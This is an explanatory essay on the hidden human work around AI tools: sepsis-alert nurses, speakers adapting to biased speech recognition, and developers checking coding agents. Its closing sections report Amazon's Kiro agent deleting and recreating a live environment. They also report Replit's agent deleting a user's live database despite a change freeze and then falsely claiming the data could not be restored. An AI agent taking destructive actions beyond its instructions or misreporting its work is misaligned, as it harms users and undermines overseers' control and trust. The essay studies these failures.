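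One of these nurses watched an iPad that showed every emergency patient as a coloured card. A red card meant a high risk of sepsis, and a black card meant the patient already met the criteria. For each red or black card, the nurse read the patient's chart and phoned the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agreed that it was probably sepsis, the nurse made sure the patient got each item of the standard treatment on time. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that during the six-month pilot, about 14 patients a day met the criteria and another seven were at high risk. At ten minutes each, that would take three and a half hours a day, on top of the nurses' other duties.

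Elish and the sociologist Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the project for two years and published *Repairing Innovation* in 2020. Elish was independently funded but had written papers with the Duke team.

The phone calls were difficult. Nurses do not normally tell senior doctors what to look for, and these nurses worked in another part of the hospital and had often never met the doctors they were calling. In Hao's MIT Technology Review article *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, one nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. One doctor described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". Another had noticed that ordering a blood culture reliably brought a call an hour later, as though the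 alert merely reflected the doctor's own suspicion. But this doctor conceded that ordering a culture meant thinking about infection without being worried enough to start the full treatment, which is when a reminder might help.

The nurses found ways to make doctors more receptive to their calls. They discussed several patients in one call, avoided the change of shift and asked whether it was a good time to talk. They also had to defend a score that they could not explain. In the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, who helped lead the team, says that when doctors asked why the software had flagged someone, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm". So the nurses studied the chart before they called and made their own clinical case. If a doctor still disagreed, the nurses usually deferred, because the doctor had seen the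 patient and they had not.

Some of the staff's explanations were wrong. One nurse believed that the software searched the records for keywords, and one doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. A nurse's own reading of the chart is safer than either, but a sick person's chart usually contains something that fits sepsis. A nurse who looks for reasons to support an alert may therefore find them even when the alert is false.

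Tact also delayed the calls. Hao reports that the nurses decided to make one call a day about several patients, and Sandhu and colleagues found that nurses sometimes waited for more test results before they felt confident enough to call. Both habits made the calls easier to accept, but lost some of the early warning the tool was meant to give.

### Why Elish and Watkins call it repair

Elish and Watkins take literally the word "disruptive", which is often used to praise new technology. Sepsis Watch broke things that had been working, such as the understanding of who may tell whom what to do, and somebody had to mend them before the tool could be useful. *Disruption and Repair*, from Data & Society, the institute that published the study, describes these as breakages of "social norms, expectations, and contexts". Mending relations between the people around a machine is repair work, which differs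 from patchwork, or filling gaps in what the machine does. The nurses did some of both, because they also filtered out alerts that made no sense.

This work is easy to miss because the software records which treatments a patient received, but not a nurse's decision to wait until a doctor had finished handling an emergency. Data & Society also points to status. People who value AI tend to value inventing it, typically done by men in elite jobs, more than the daily work that makes it function. People also often mistake nurses' social skill for a pleasant personality, but nurses need to know the disease, the department and the doctor to time a call so that a busy doctor will act on it.

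Counting this work matters for the budget as well as for the nurses' pride. Ulloa and colleagues point out that staff time was the largest resource the project needed. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* relays a report that repair work was difficult and emotional and affected nurses' well-being. A hospital that bought the software and copied only the iPad app would leave out much of what made the system work.

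### What the tool achieved

Royer (2020), summarizing *Repairing Innovation*, writes that hospital managers believed Sepsis Watch had greatly improved care. Hao found anecdotal reports of far fewer deaths. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which helped build the tool, reports that the share of patients receiving all the recommended treatments within three hours doubled.

The staff did change what they did, but this may not have saved many lives. A review of earlier research found no evidence that following this set of treatments, which US regulators use to grade hospitals, reduces deaths (CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths*). In a study of 590 patients, *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, the apparent benefit disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how complicated each case was. Patients with straightforward sepsis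 are more likely both to get the standard treatment and to survive.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the software. Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls had helped just by keeping sepsis on the doctors' minds. One doctor told Sandhu and colleagues about imagining the Sepsis Watch nurses upstairs looking down, and thought the extra vigilance was probably good. A hospital could separate the effect of the software from that of the calls by having nurses make the same calls about patients picked by a simple checklist.

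Better evidence on deaths comes from two emergency departments in San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 6,217 patients treated before and after the departments began sending nurses alerts from a different tool. The death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points. Other things may have changed in those years, but the result is some evidence that sepsis prediction can be useful.

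### Epic's model and its critics

Duke built its tool for one emergency department. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record systems to hospitals across the United States, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals switched on.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. The model had flagged only 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, and 88 percent of the 6,971 patients it flagged did not have the condition, according to figures in Mind Matters (2021). Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the poor performance to how Epic defined sepsis in the training data. Epic used billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. The model therefore partly learned to predict what doctors were already about to do.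 A follow-up study, reported in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), supported this explanation.

Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers had skipped the testing and tuning hospitals must do before using the model, and that other studies had reached different results. It later pointed out, in the Becker's article *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, that each hospital chooses its own threshold and that a lower one gives earlier alerts. But a hospital that lowers its threshold to catch more than a third of cases must also accept more false alarms, and the Michigan staff would already have had about seven false alarms for every real case.

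In November 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records and which uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. The most thorough test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covers 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the versions fairly, the researchers set each version's threshold so that it caught 60 percent of cases. A smaller study, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), tested the second version at three Boston-area hospitals without training it on local records.

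| Test | Version | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, untrained locally | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better. It typically flagged patients with sepsis 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed any sign of suspecting it, depending on the hospital. Still, at least about three-quarters of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on such early scores. Those patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, and staff had to care for them without the tool.

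The table counts each patient once, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes and can raise the alarm repeatedly. Tuttle and colleagues found about six false alerts for each true one when they counted by patient, and 24 when they assessed the predictions hour by hour. Wong and colleagues recommend muting the tool for a while after each alert, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the tool did barely better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often set off an alert too early to count as correct, and the mute then hides the later alert that would have counted. Muting would do less harm than this suggests if a nurse kept watching the patient after the first alert, but the hospital would then depend on someone remembering to do so.

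A meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, found that the performance of such tools varies between hospitals. In 2026 Epic responded by telling Vaidya, a health technology journalist, that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models, and that it advises customers to test and adapt the tools locally. The first point is fair, although more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025. The advice is also sound, but it gives hospitals more work, and a small rural hospital may not have the data scientists that a university hospital has to do it.

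AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech* says that developers tend to know more about building a model than about how a hospital could use it to make a difference, and recommends paying more attention to process and people. Duke's experience supports this. It also means that the software accounts for only part of what a hospital spends to get the result.

### When a nurse doubts the alert

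Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the computer flagged her for sepsis. The nurse in charge told him to start intravenous fluids, the standard response. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid might end up in her lungs. He warned about this, but the nurse in charge told him to go ahead because of the alert. He refused, and a doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*.

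The hospital would not discuss the case, so only Hart's side is public. The woman may have had sepsis, as the alert indicated. The danger came from a rule that required fluids on the basis of a risk score, without anyone checking whether she could tolerate them. Hart made up for that rule as much as for the software, and he had to disobey a colleague to do it.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, describes a more routine problem. He estimates that half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, which would be a low rate for sepsis prediction. But hospital policy requires staff to check every one, which takes them away from patients they already know are in danger. Kaiser says its tools support clinicians, who make the decisions. This doesn't address Mitchell's complaint, because he can reject an alert only after spending time checking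 it.

Hospitals can also give up on a tool. UC Davis Health tried a chest sensor called BioButton for about a year on a ward for bone marrow transplant patients. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, found its alerts too vague to act on and says nurses noticed the sickest patients before the device did. The hospital decided not to adopt it because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Many hospitals also switched off Epic's first sepsis model, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*.

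### Blame for following and blame for overriding

When Sepsis Watch was new, some doctors asked the nurses who phoned them whether the calls had to do with lawsuits. The doctors worried that they might be sued for malpractice if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. An alert that a doctor overrides stays in the records with a timestamp.

Following every alert is no safer. In the hospital with 182 alerts, a doctor who treated every flagged patient would give 142 people antibiotics and fluids they did not need, and the fluids could kill someone like Hart's patient. A doctor who overrode every alert would be right 142 times but would fail 40 patients who needed treatment. Clinicians are in a double bind because either choice can harm a patient and later look careless. They could escape it only by knowing which alerts were true, and then they would not need the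 tool.

Doctors have always had to act on uncertain evidence. A colleague's warning can create the same dilemma as a software alert, but the colleague can give a reason for it. A score with no explanation leaves the doctor to guess what the software detected, and hindsight makes that guess look easier than it was. A jury in a malpractice case would know what happened to the patient and would hear about the one alert that mattered, but probably not about the dozens of false ones before it.

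It would be fairer to judge clinicians by how they responded to the alert. A doctor who examined the patient and had a sensible reason for overriding the tool has done their job, even if the reason turned out to be wrong. A doctor who dismissed the alert without reading it is at fault, but the hospital should share the blame if it had sent that doctor hundreds of false alerts.

Nurses have less freedom than doctors to act on their own judgment. Hart could object, but he could not order a different drug. If the doctor had not overheard the argument, Hart would have had to choose between protecting his patient and following his instructions. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes how American social workers, home carers and teachers often cannot refuse an AI tool, and then get the blame when it fails. Hospital nurses are better protected because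 they have licences and, in some places, strong unions. But a hospital that expects nurses to catch bad alerts should make it safe for them to refuse an order based on one.

### Is this just what medical tools are like?

Sendak, Futoma and colleagues have a good reply to complaints about unexplained scores, which is that doctors rely every day on laboratory tests whose workings they do not understand, and that "the human body is a black box" as well. Doctors also have to interpret temperature readings and scans before deciding on a treatment. On this view, interpreting a sepsis score is ordinary clinical work, and it is misleading to call it compensation for a defective machine.

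The comparison with laboratory tests holds for interpretation but is weaker on trust. Regulators check that laboratory tests are reliable, and doctors can look up how often each test is wrong. The Duke team, by contrast, worked with regulatory officials to ensure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support rather than a diagnostic device. Hospitals often have to check such tools themselves, although this is beginning to change. In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its sepsis tool. Also, a doctor usually orders a laboratory test to answer a question, whereas a sepsis alert arrives without being requested and someone has to deal with it.

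The work can still be worth doing. The Duke nurses helped design the app, and many were proud of their new role. One preferred it to lifting and cleaning patients because it let her "use my mind in a different way". Four of the 15 people whom Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped develop the programme, which may have made the group more enthusiastic than most. But the nurses also had some power to change the work. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring them to phone doctors who had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment, since neither the nurses nor the doctors had wanted those calls.

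## People who change how they speak for voice systems

Unlike the nurses Duke paid for their time on Sepsis Watch, people who make up for the limits of voice assistants, dictation software and automated phone lines get no pay for it. They do it mostly by changing how they talk, and some have to change far more than others.

### How software learns to recognise speech

Developers train speech recognition software on thousands of hours of recordings, many of them paired with correct transcripts. The software learns which sounds usually go with which words, and which words tend to follow each other. If a sound is unclear, the software can use the words that usually follow "a cup of" to work out that somebody asked for tea and not key.

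Both kinds of knowledge are weakest for speech that is rare in the training material. African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak to varying degrees, has its own regular grammar and pronunciation. Its speakers may say "tes'" for "test", and software trained on few such recordings may transcribe it as a different word. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites an estimate that the dialect makes up at most 0.18 percent of the documents in open collections of training text.

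The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person said. Suppose someone says "please call my sister about the test" and the transcript reads "please call sister about the desk now". The software has replaced "test" with "desk", left out "my" and added "now". That makes three errors for seven spoken words, an error rate of 43 percent.

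The formula counts every word equally, although a wrong digit in a phone number usually matters more than a missing "the". *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes two models that both had error rates near 10 percent on the same recordings. One got 87 percent of the important details right, such as phone numbers and file paths, and the other got 79 percent.

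### The 2020 audit

The best-known test of how these errors differ between groups of speakers is now mainly of historical interest. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Black men had the highest rate, 41 percent. Transcripts were more than half wrong, and so arguably useless, for 23 percent of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6 percent of the white speakers'.

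Unfamiliar words did not explain the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers, since at least 98 percent of the words each group used appeared somewhere in the software's transcripts. The researchers also compared identical short phrases spoken by both groups, such as "and my mother was a", and the error rates for Black speakers were still about twice as high. They concluded that the software had trouble with Black speakers' pronunciation and rhythm, probably because developers had trained it on too few recordings of them.

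All the white speakers came from California and all the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so region might partly explain the difference in error rates. But error rates for the Black speakers in Rochester, New York, who used few features of the dialect, were similar to those for the white Californians, which suggests that dialect mattered more than region.

The audit got a lot of attention from researchers. But according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with what companies disclose, the five providers apparently did not disclose the unequal error rates as a risk before or after the audit.

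### Which gaps have closed

Some gaps have since narrowed or closed. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested software from four of the same companies on speakers from the Pacific Northwest, including members of the Yakama, a Native American people. The table gives the word error rates.

| Company | White | African American | Mexican American | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
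| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

IBM's software did equally well for white and African American speakers, and Amazon's did almost equally well for both groups. But both did worse for Mexican Americans, a gap that would not have shown up in a test of only Black and white speakers.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available speech recognition models on Americans reading the same sentences aloud. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on all nine, though on one, OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, the gap between Black and white speakers was not statistically significant. The model with the fewest errors overall, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8 percent for white speakers.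 A Black user would have fewer errors to correct with this model than with any of the others, but still about three times as many as a white user.

A script hides differences in grammar because everyone reads the same words. Mojarad and Tang used interviews instead, and found that leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", raised the error rate for the whole utterance, while shortening "test" to "tes'" mainly affected that one word. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of these two features did not consistently shrink.

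The trend is discouraging for second-language accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, the researchers compared a standard American or British accent with whichever accent the software handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. A typical second-language speaker would face a smaller gap, because the researchers picked the worst case.

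A newer or larger model can also do worse than an older or smaller one. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper-large-v3 made more errors on Indian accents than a model one-sixth its size from the same family. About half of those errors were words nobody had said. In one transcript, "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens".

Speech recognition still has high error rates for people with speech and language disabilities. Aphasia, which often follows a stroke, makes it hard to find words and put them together. In a 2025 test cited in *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026), the best of four systems had a median error rate of about 21 percent on the speech of people with aphasia. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) reports that the software is too inaccurate to be practical for everyday use by people with moderate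 to severe speech disabilities.

Developers can make speech recognition more accurate for a poorly served group by collecting recordings of that group's speech. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* describes a large collection of children's speech and a competition to build models with it. The resulting model makes roughly half as many errors as the leading open alternatives. Its error rate is 5 percent for children of 12 and over, but 31 percent for three- and four-year-olds.

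### How speakers adapt

In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021), Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues asked 30 African Americans to keep a diary of their experiences with voice technology for two weeks. Twenty-eight said they had changed how they spoke to get better results. One said it usually worked to "talk real clear, and don't use slang words". Others gave up on speaking and did the task by hand. A woman in her fifties found that her dictated message needed so many corrections that she might as well have typed it.

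Twenty of the 30 participants said that having to change their speech bothered them. One, from Baltimore, objected to changing "how I speak and who I am, just to talk to technology". Five blamed themselves for the errors, saying, for example, that they talked too fast.

These numbers do not represent African Americans in general, because the researchers, some of whom worked at Google, chose people who already believed the errors came from the way they spoke. The study also had no white comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that some problems, such as a phone dialling the wrong contact, may be just as common for everyone.

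Later research examined how people's speech changes. The Acoustical Society of America's *Machine Listening* (2024) describes a study in which speakers of African American English changed their speed and pitch depending on whether they were talking to voice technology or a person. Mengesha and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people draw out their vowels after a voice assistant gets something wrong. Some people switch to another way of speaking altogether. *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, a study of Black older adults who used a voice assistant to look up health information, is named after the habit of moving between dialects or languages to suit the listener.

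Voice systems may still misunderstand people who change how they speak. The linguist Li-Fang Lai studied speakers from eastern Tennessee, where people pronounce several vowels differently from most other Americans. These vowels accounted for half of the errors that one recognition system made on their speech. Speakers who said they adjusted or suppressed their accent still got errors, mostly on the same vowels, according to the Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors* (2026). Lai suggests that people can change the words and sounds they notice, but have little conscious control over their vowels. The analysis is exploratory, but if it is right, advice to "speak clearly" would help these speakers little.

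### When people cannot opt out

Someone who finds dictation annoying can usually type. People have less choice when a company, clinic or employer has picked the software for them.

In Kenya, the company MsingiAI spent a week testing an automated voice service that farmers could ring from an ordinary phone. *肯亞語音AI試接農民電話，混語與口音考驗辨識* (林, 2026) reports that Kenyan speakers may switch between Swahili and English within a sentence or even a word, and that accents change how they pronounce place names. Farmers pay for the call, so every repeated sentence costs them money. If such a service replaced a human adviser, farmers would have to pay for the repetition or go without advice.

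Patients may not know the software has made a mistake. *Decoding disparities* tested four systems on conversations between nurses and patients receiving care at home. The most accurate had a median error rate of 39 percent. It did especially badly on short replies, partly because it attributed them to the wrong speaker. A review of research on clinical notes, *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, reports that Google's and Amazon's software got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90 percent of the time. Those sounds may be a patient's whole answer to a question about pain. The review also reports that commercial systems made more errors for Black speakers on features such as filler words and repetitions.

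Someone dictating a text message can see a transcription mistake and say the sentence again. Patients usually don't see the transcript of what they said, and neither do job applicants when software processes their recorded interviews. Koenecke and colleagues warned about this use in interviews in 2020. Applicants who suspect a problem can only speak carefully throughout, which takes attention away from their answers.

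Speech software can be unfair to some speakers even when it transcribes them accurately. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026), a British pilot study, tested software that screens speech for signs of cognitive decline. The transcripts were about as accurate for multilingual speakers as for people who spoke only English, but the software wrongly flagged 28 to 37 percent of healthy multilingual speakers, compared with 12 to 16 percent of healthy English-only speakers. Clearer pronunciation would probably not have helped the multilingual speakers, because transcription errors were not the main problem.

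### What average accuracy hides

Suppose 90 of a product's 100 users have an error rate of 5 percent and the other ten have a rate of 25 percent. The average is 7 percent. If the developer cuts the larger group's rate to 3 percent and does nothing for the smaller group, the average falls to 5.2 percent and the product looks much better. But if everyone dictates 200 words a day, people in the larger group now have six errors to correct each day, while people in the smaller group still have 50.

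Developers often publish no figures that would reveal this. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of 61 evaluations developers had reported for their English speech recognition considered accents at all. Markl and Lai, in *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition*, argue that developers should report results separately for each group of speakers. This is starting to happen. In May 2026 a popular public ranking of speech recognition models added separate averages for American and other accents, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). Hugging Face, which hosts the ranking, leaves the new recordings out of the default average. This is reasonable, because models could gain an advantage if their developers bought similar recordings from the same suppliers. But anyone who looks only at the default average will still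 miss the difference between accents.

Users' efforts to be understood can also hide how poorly a system recognizes their accents. If a company counts only whether a command succeeded, it can't tell a user who put on a different accent from one who spoke naturally.

Two people can pay the same price for a phone, but one of them has to make the extra effort of changing how they speak to use its voice system. Developers probably did not intend this, and they cannot collect equal amounts of speech in every accent. That is a fair excuse when a dialect has a few hundred speakers, but a poor one for African American English, which has millions of speakers and a public archive of recordings that researchers have used for years.

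### Don't people always adjust to their listeners?

People slow down for tourists, avoid slang with their grandparents and speak more formally in court. Linguists call this accommodation, and most of it is harmless. Speakers of every background also do this with voice assistants, so it may not be obvious why anyone would object when African Americans do.

In a conversation between two people, both can adjust. A listener who struggles with an unfamiliar accent can ask a question, guess from the speaker's face and get used to the accent within a few minutes. Most speech recognition software does not learn from a user's corrections in this way, so a person may have to make the same change to their speech every day for years. Software can be adapted to one voice, but somebody has to do it. In the *DIY* study, a researcher with a speech disability did this developer's work, customising a recogniser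 and writing instructions that others could follow without a research team.

Human listeners do not always share the effort fairly either. Mengesha and colleagues point to a long record of discrimination against African American speech in schools, courts, hospitals, housing and employment. Although a machine could in principle treat speakers more fairly than a prejudiced interviewer, this record means that voice software often requires extra effort from people who already have to make it elsewhere, and who may take the requirement as a judgement on how they talk.

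It also matters whether speakers can refuse to adapt. Changing one's accent to set a kitchen timer is a small nuisance, and anyone tired of it can set the timer by hand. A patient who refuses to adapt may get an incorrect medical note, and a job applicant who refuses may not get the job. In those settings, the institution that chose the software should adapt instead, for example by having a person check the transcript or offering another way to answer.

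American law has sometimes expected human listeners to adapt to the speaker. In 1979 a federal court in Michigan heard the case of eleven Black children whose school had wrongly placed them in special education because its teachers and tests had failed to recognise their command of English. The court ordered the school district to develop teaching methods that took the children's dialect into account, rather than telling the children to speak differently.

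## Checking the work of coding agents and chatbots

Someone who dictates a message knows what it should say and can usually spot a wrong word at a glance. Checking is harder for someone who asks a chatbot for a legal argument or tells a coding agent to add a feature to a website, because they may not know what the right answer looks like. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and can edit files, run commands and install other people's code on a computer. As of late 2026, the best agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and someone then has to check whether the result is good.

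### Why fluent work is slow to check

Programmers know why each line of their own code is there, but a reviewer has to work it out. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of them, 59 percent found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and about half had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. A person who has misunderstood a task often writes something visibly confused, which warns the reader, but AI systems tend to produce mistakes in the same clean style as everything else.

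Reviewers also have much more to read. In the same survey, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed developers over time, found that they were spending less time writing code and more on verification. But not all of them became more careful. One recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier.

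Wu and colleagues' figures come from volunteers describing their own habits, so they are only a rough guide to what developers in general do. The researchers also discarded 380 of their 583 submissions, mostly because people had filled in the questionnaire implausibly fast. One rejected answer began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests somebody had pasted in a chatbot's reply without reading it.

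### How checking limits the gain

Suppose that a feature takes a programmer ten hours to write. An agent can write it *s* times faster, but the programmer then needs two hours to check it. The total gain is

gain = 10 ÷ (10 ÷ *s* + 2)

| Agent's writing speed | Time to write | Time to check | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3.3 times |
| 100 times faster | 6 minutes | 2 hours | 4.8 times |
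| 1,000 times faster | 36 seconds | 2 hours | 5.0 times |

However fast the agent gets, the programmer can't work more than five times faster without cutting the two hours of checking. With the agent that is 100 times faster, checking takes up 95 percent of the time, so a programmer in a hurry has almost nothing else to cut.

Some companies already seem to produce more code than people can read. Developers spend 10 to 15 percent of their time on code review, according to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of comments by automated reviewers. The AI company Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. If every line still needed as much review as before, review would take up 80 to 120 percent of the working week. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different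 places and AI-written code can be wordier. But people at such a company must be reading each line less carefully or leaving much of the reading to software.

Useful output can rise much less than the amount of code. Kwa (2026), of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assumes that Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. Under a standard economic formula, an eightfold rise in code would then multiply their output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. In this formula, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If each piece of code instead required a fixed amount of human work, neither code nor total output could more than double. Kwa takes the eightfold rise as proof that the limit is not that strict. It may also mean that people have stopped doing some of the work that used to go with each piece of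 code, such as reading it. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and he accepts that wordier code could bring the estimate down to about two.

METR has also tried to measure the gain directly. In a trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. That result is out of date. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took about 18 percent less time with AI and 47 new ones about 4 percent less, though either group's result could be due to chance (METR, 2026). The true saving is probably larger, because many developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it.

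METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers to estimate how much AI helped them. They typically answered that it made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

### What developers approve without looking

Reviewing an agent's code is only part of supervising it. An agent may stop midway through a task to ask for permission to run a command or open a file. A command can delete a customer's data without leaving a trace in the finished code, so even a perfect code review would miss the deletion.

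Wu and colleagues found that developers who reviewed code carefully were not especially careful about approving an agent's actions. Of the 105 developers who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions this way, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and face more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

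Developers can reasonably approve a coding agent's repeated requests to run the same harmless test without studying each one. But a dangerous request looks much like the harmless ones, and the developer is often busy with something else when it appears.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a tool that shows customers of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, what they are spending was disrupted for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who operated them,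 and that these engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It stressed that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

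These accounts are mostly consistent about the December outage but conflict over a second one, which several employees described to the newspaper. Amazon first said the second outage had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the problem was elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the system. But few engineers would choose to delete a live service to fix it, and one considering it would probably ask a colleague first. Permissions that are harmless in practice when a cautious engineer has them can be dangerous when an agent does.

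*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) treats the engineer as a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure that no human could have prevented. Plausibly, the engineer could not have stopped the deletion once it began. But before then, the engineer could have made Kiro ask before each step, and should have known that an agent working on a live system might do something drastic. The engineer may not have known how broad the permissions were, since Amazon describes them as unexpected.

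Amazon's managers could have limited the permissions and required a second approval for agents' changes. After the outage, they made peer review mandatory, which The Decoder, a technology news site, points out is hard to reconcile with the explanation of user error. Amazon had also set a target for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding every week. A company that pushes its staff to use agents should put safeguards in place first, so most of the responsibility belongs with Amazon, even if the engineer made a mistake.

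The outage was minor, but people kept arguing about its cause. According to press reports relayed by Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents from early 2026 originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before the staff meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

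### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app without a developer. He was using an agent from the company Replit that turns plain English into working software. On the ninth day the agent deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. By SaaStr's account, he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

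The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. This was false, and he recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025). The Stack mocked him for believing the agent. He should have looked for a second opinion, but a customer who has just lost a database will naturally ask the product what to do. Medsker and Virmani say that the agent lied. SaaStr also uses the word, but mentions the simpler explanation that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups.

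By the ninth day Lemkin had good reason to know that the agent did not reliably follow instructions. He could have stopped, or made a separate copy of anything he needed to keep. He did not know that his test version and the live app shared a database, and SaaStr admits that this had never occurred to anyone there. A professional developer would probably have asked whether the two were separate. But Replit was offering the product to people who were not developers, and it gave them no way to enforce a freeze. They could only tell the agent not to change anything, and even a warning in capital letters could not block a change.

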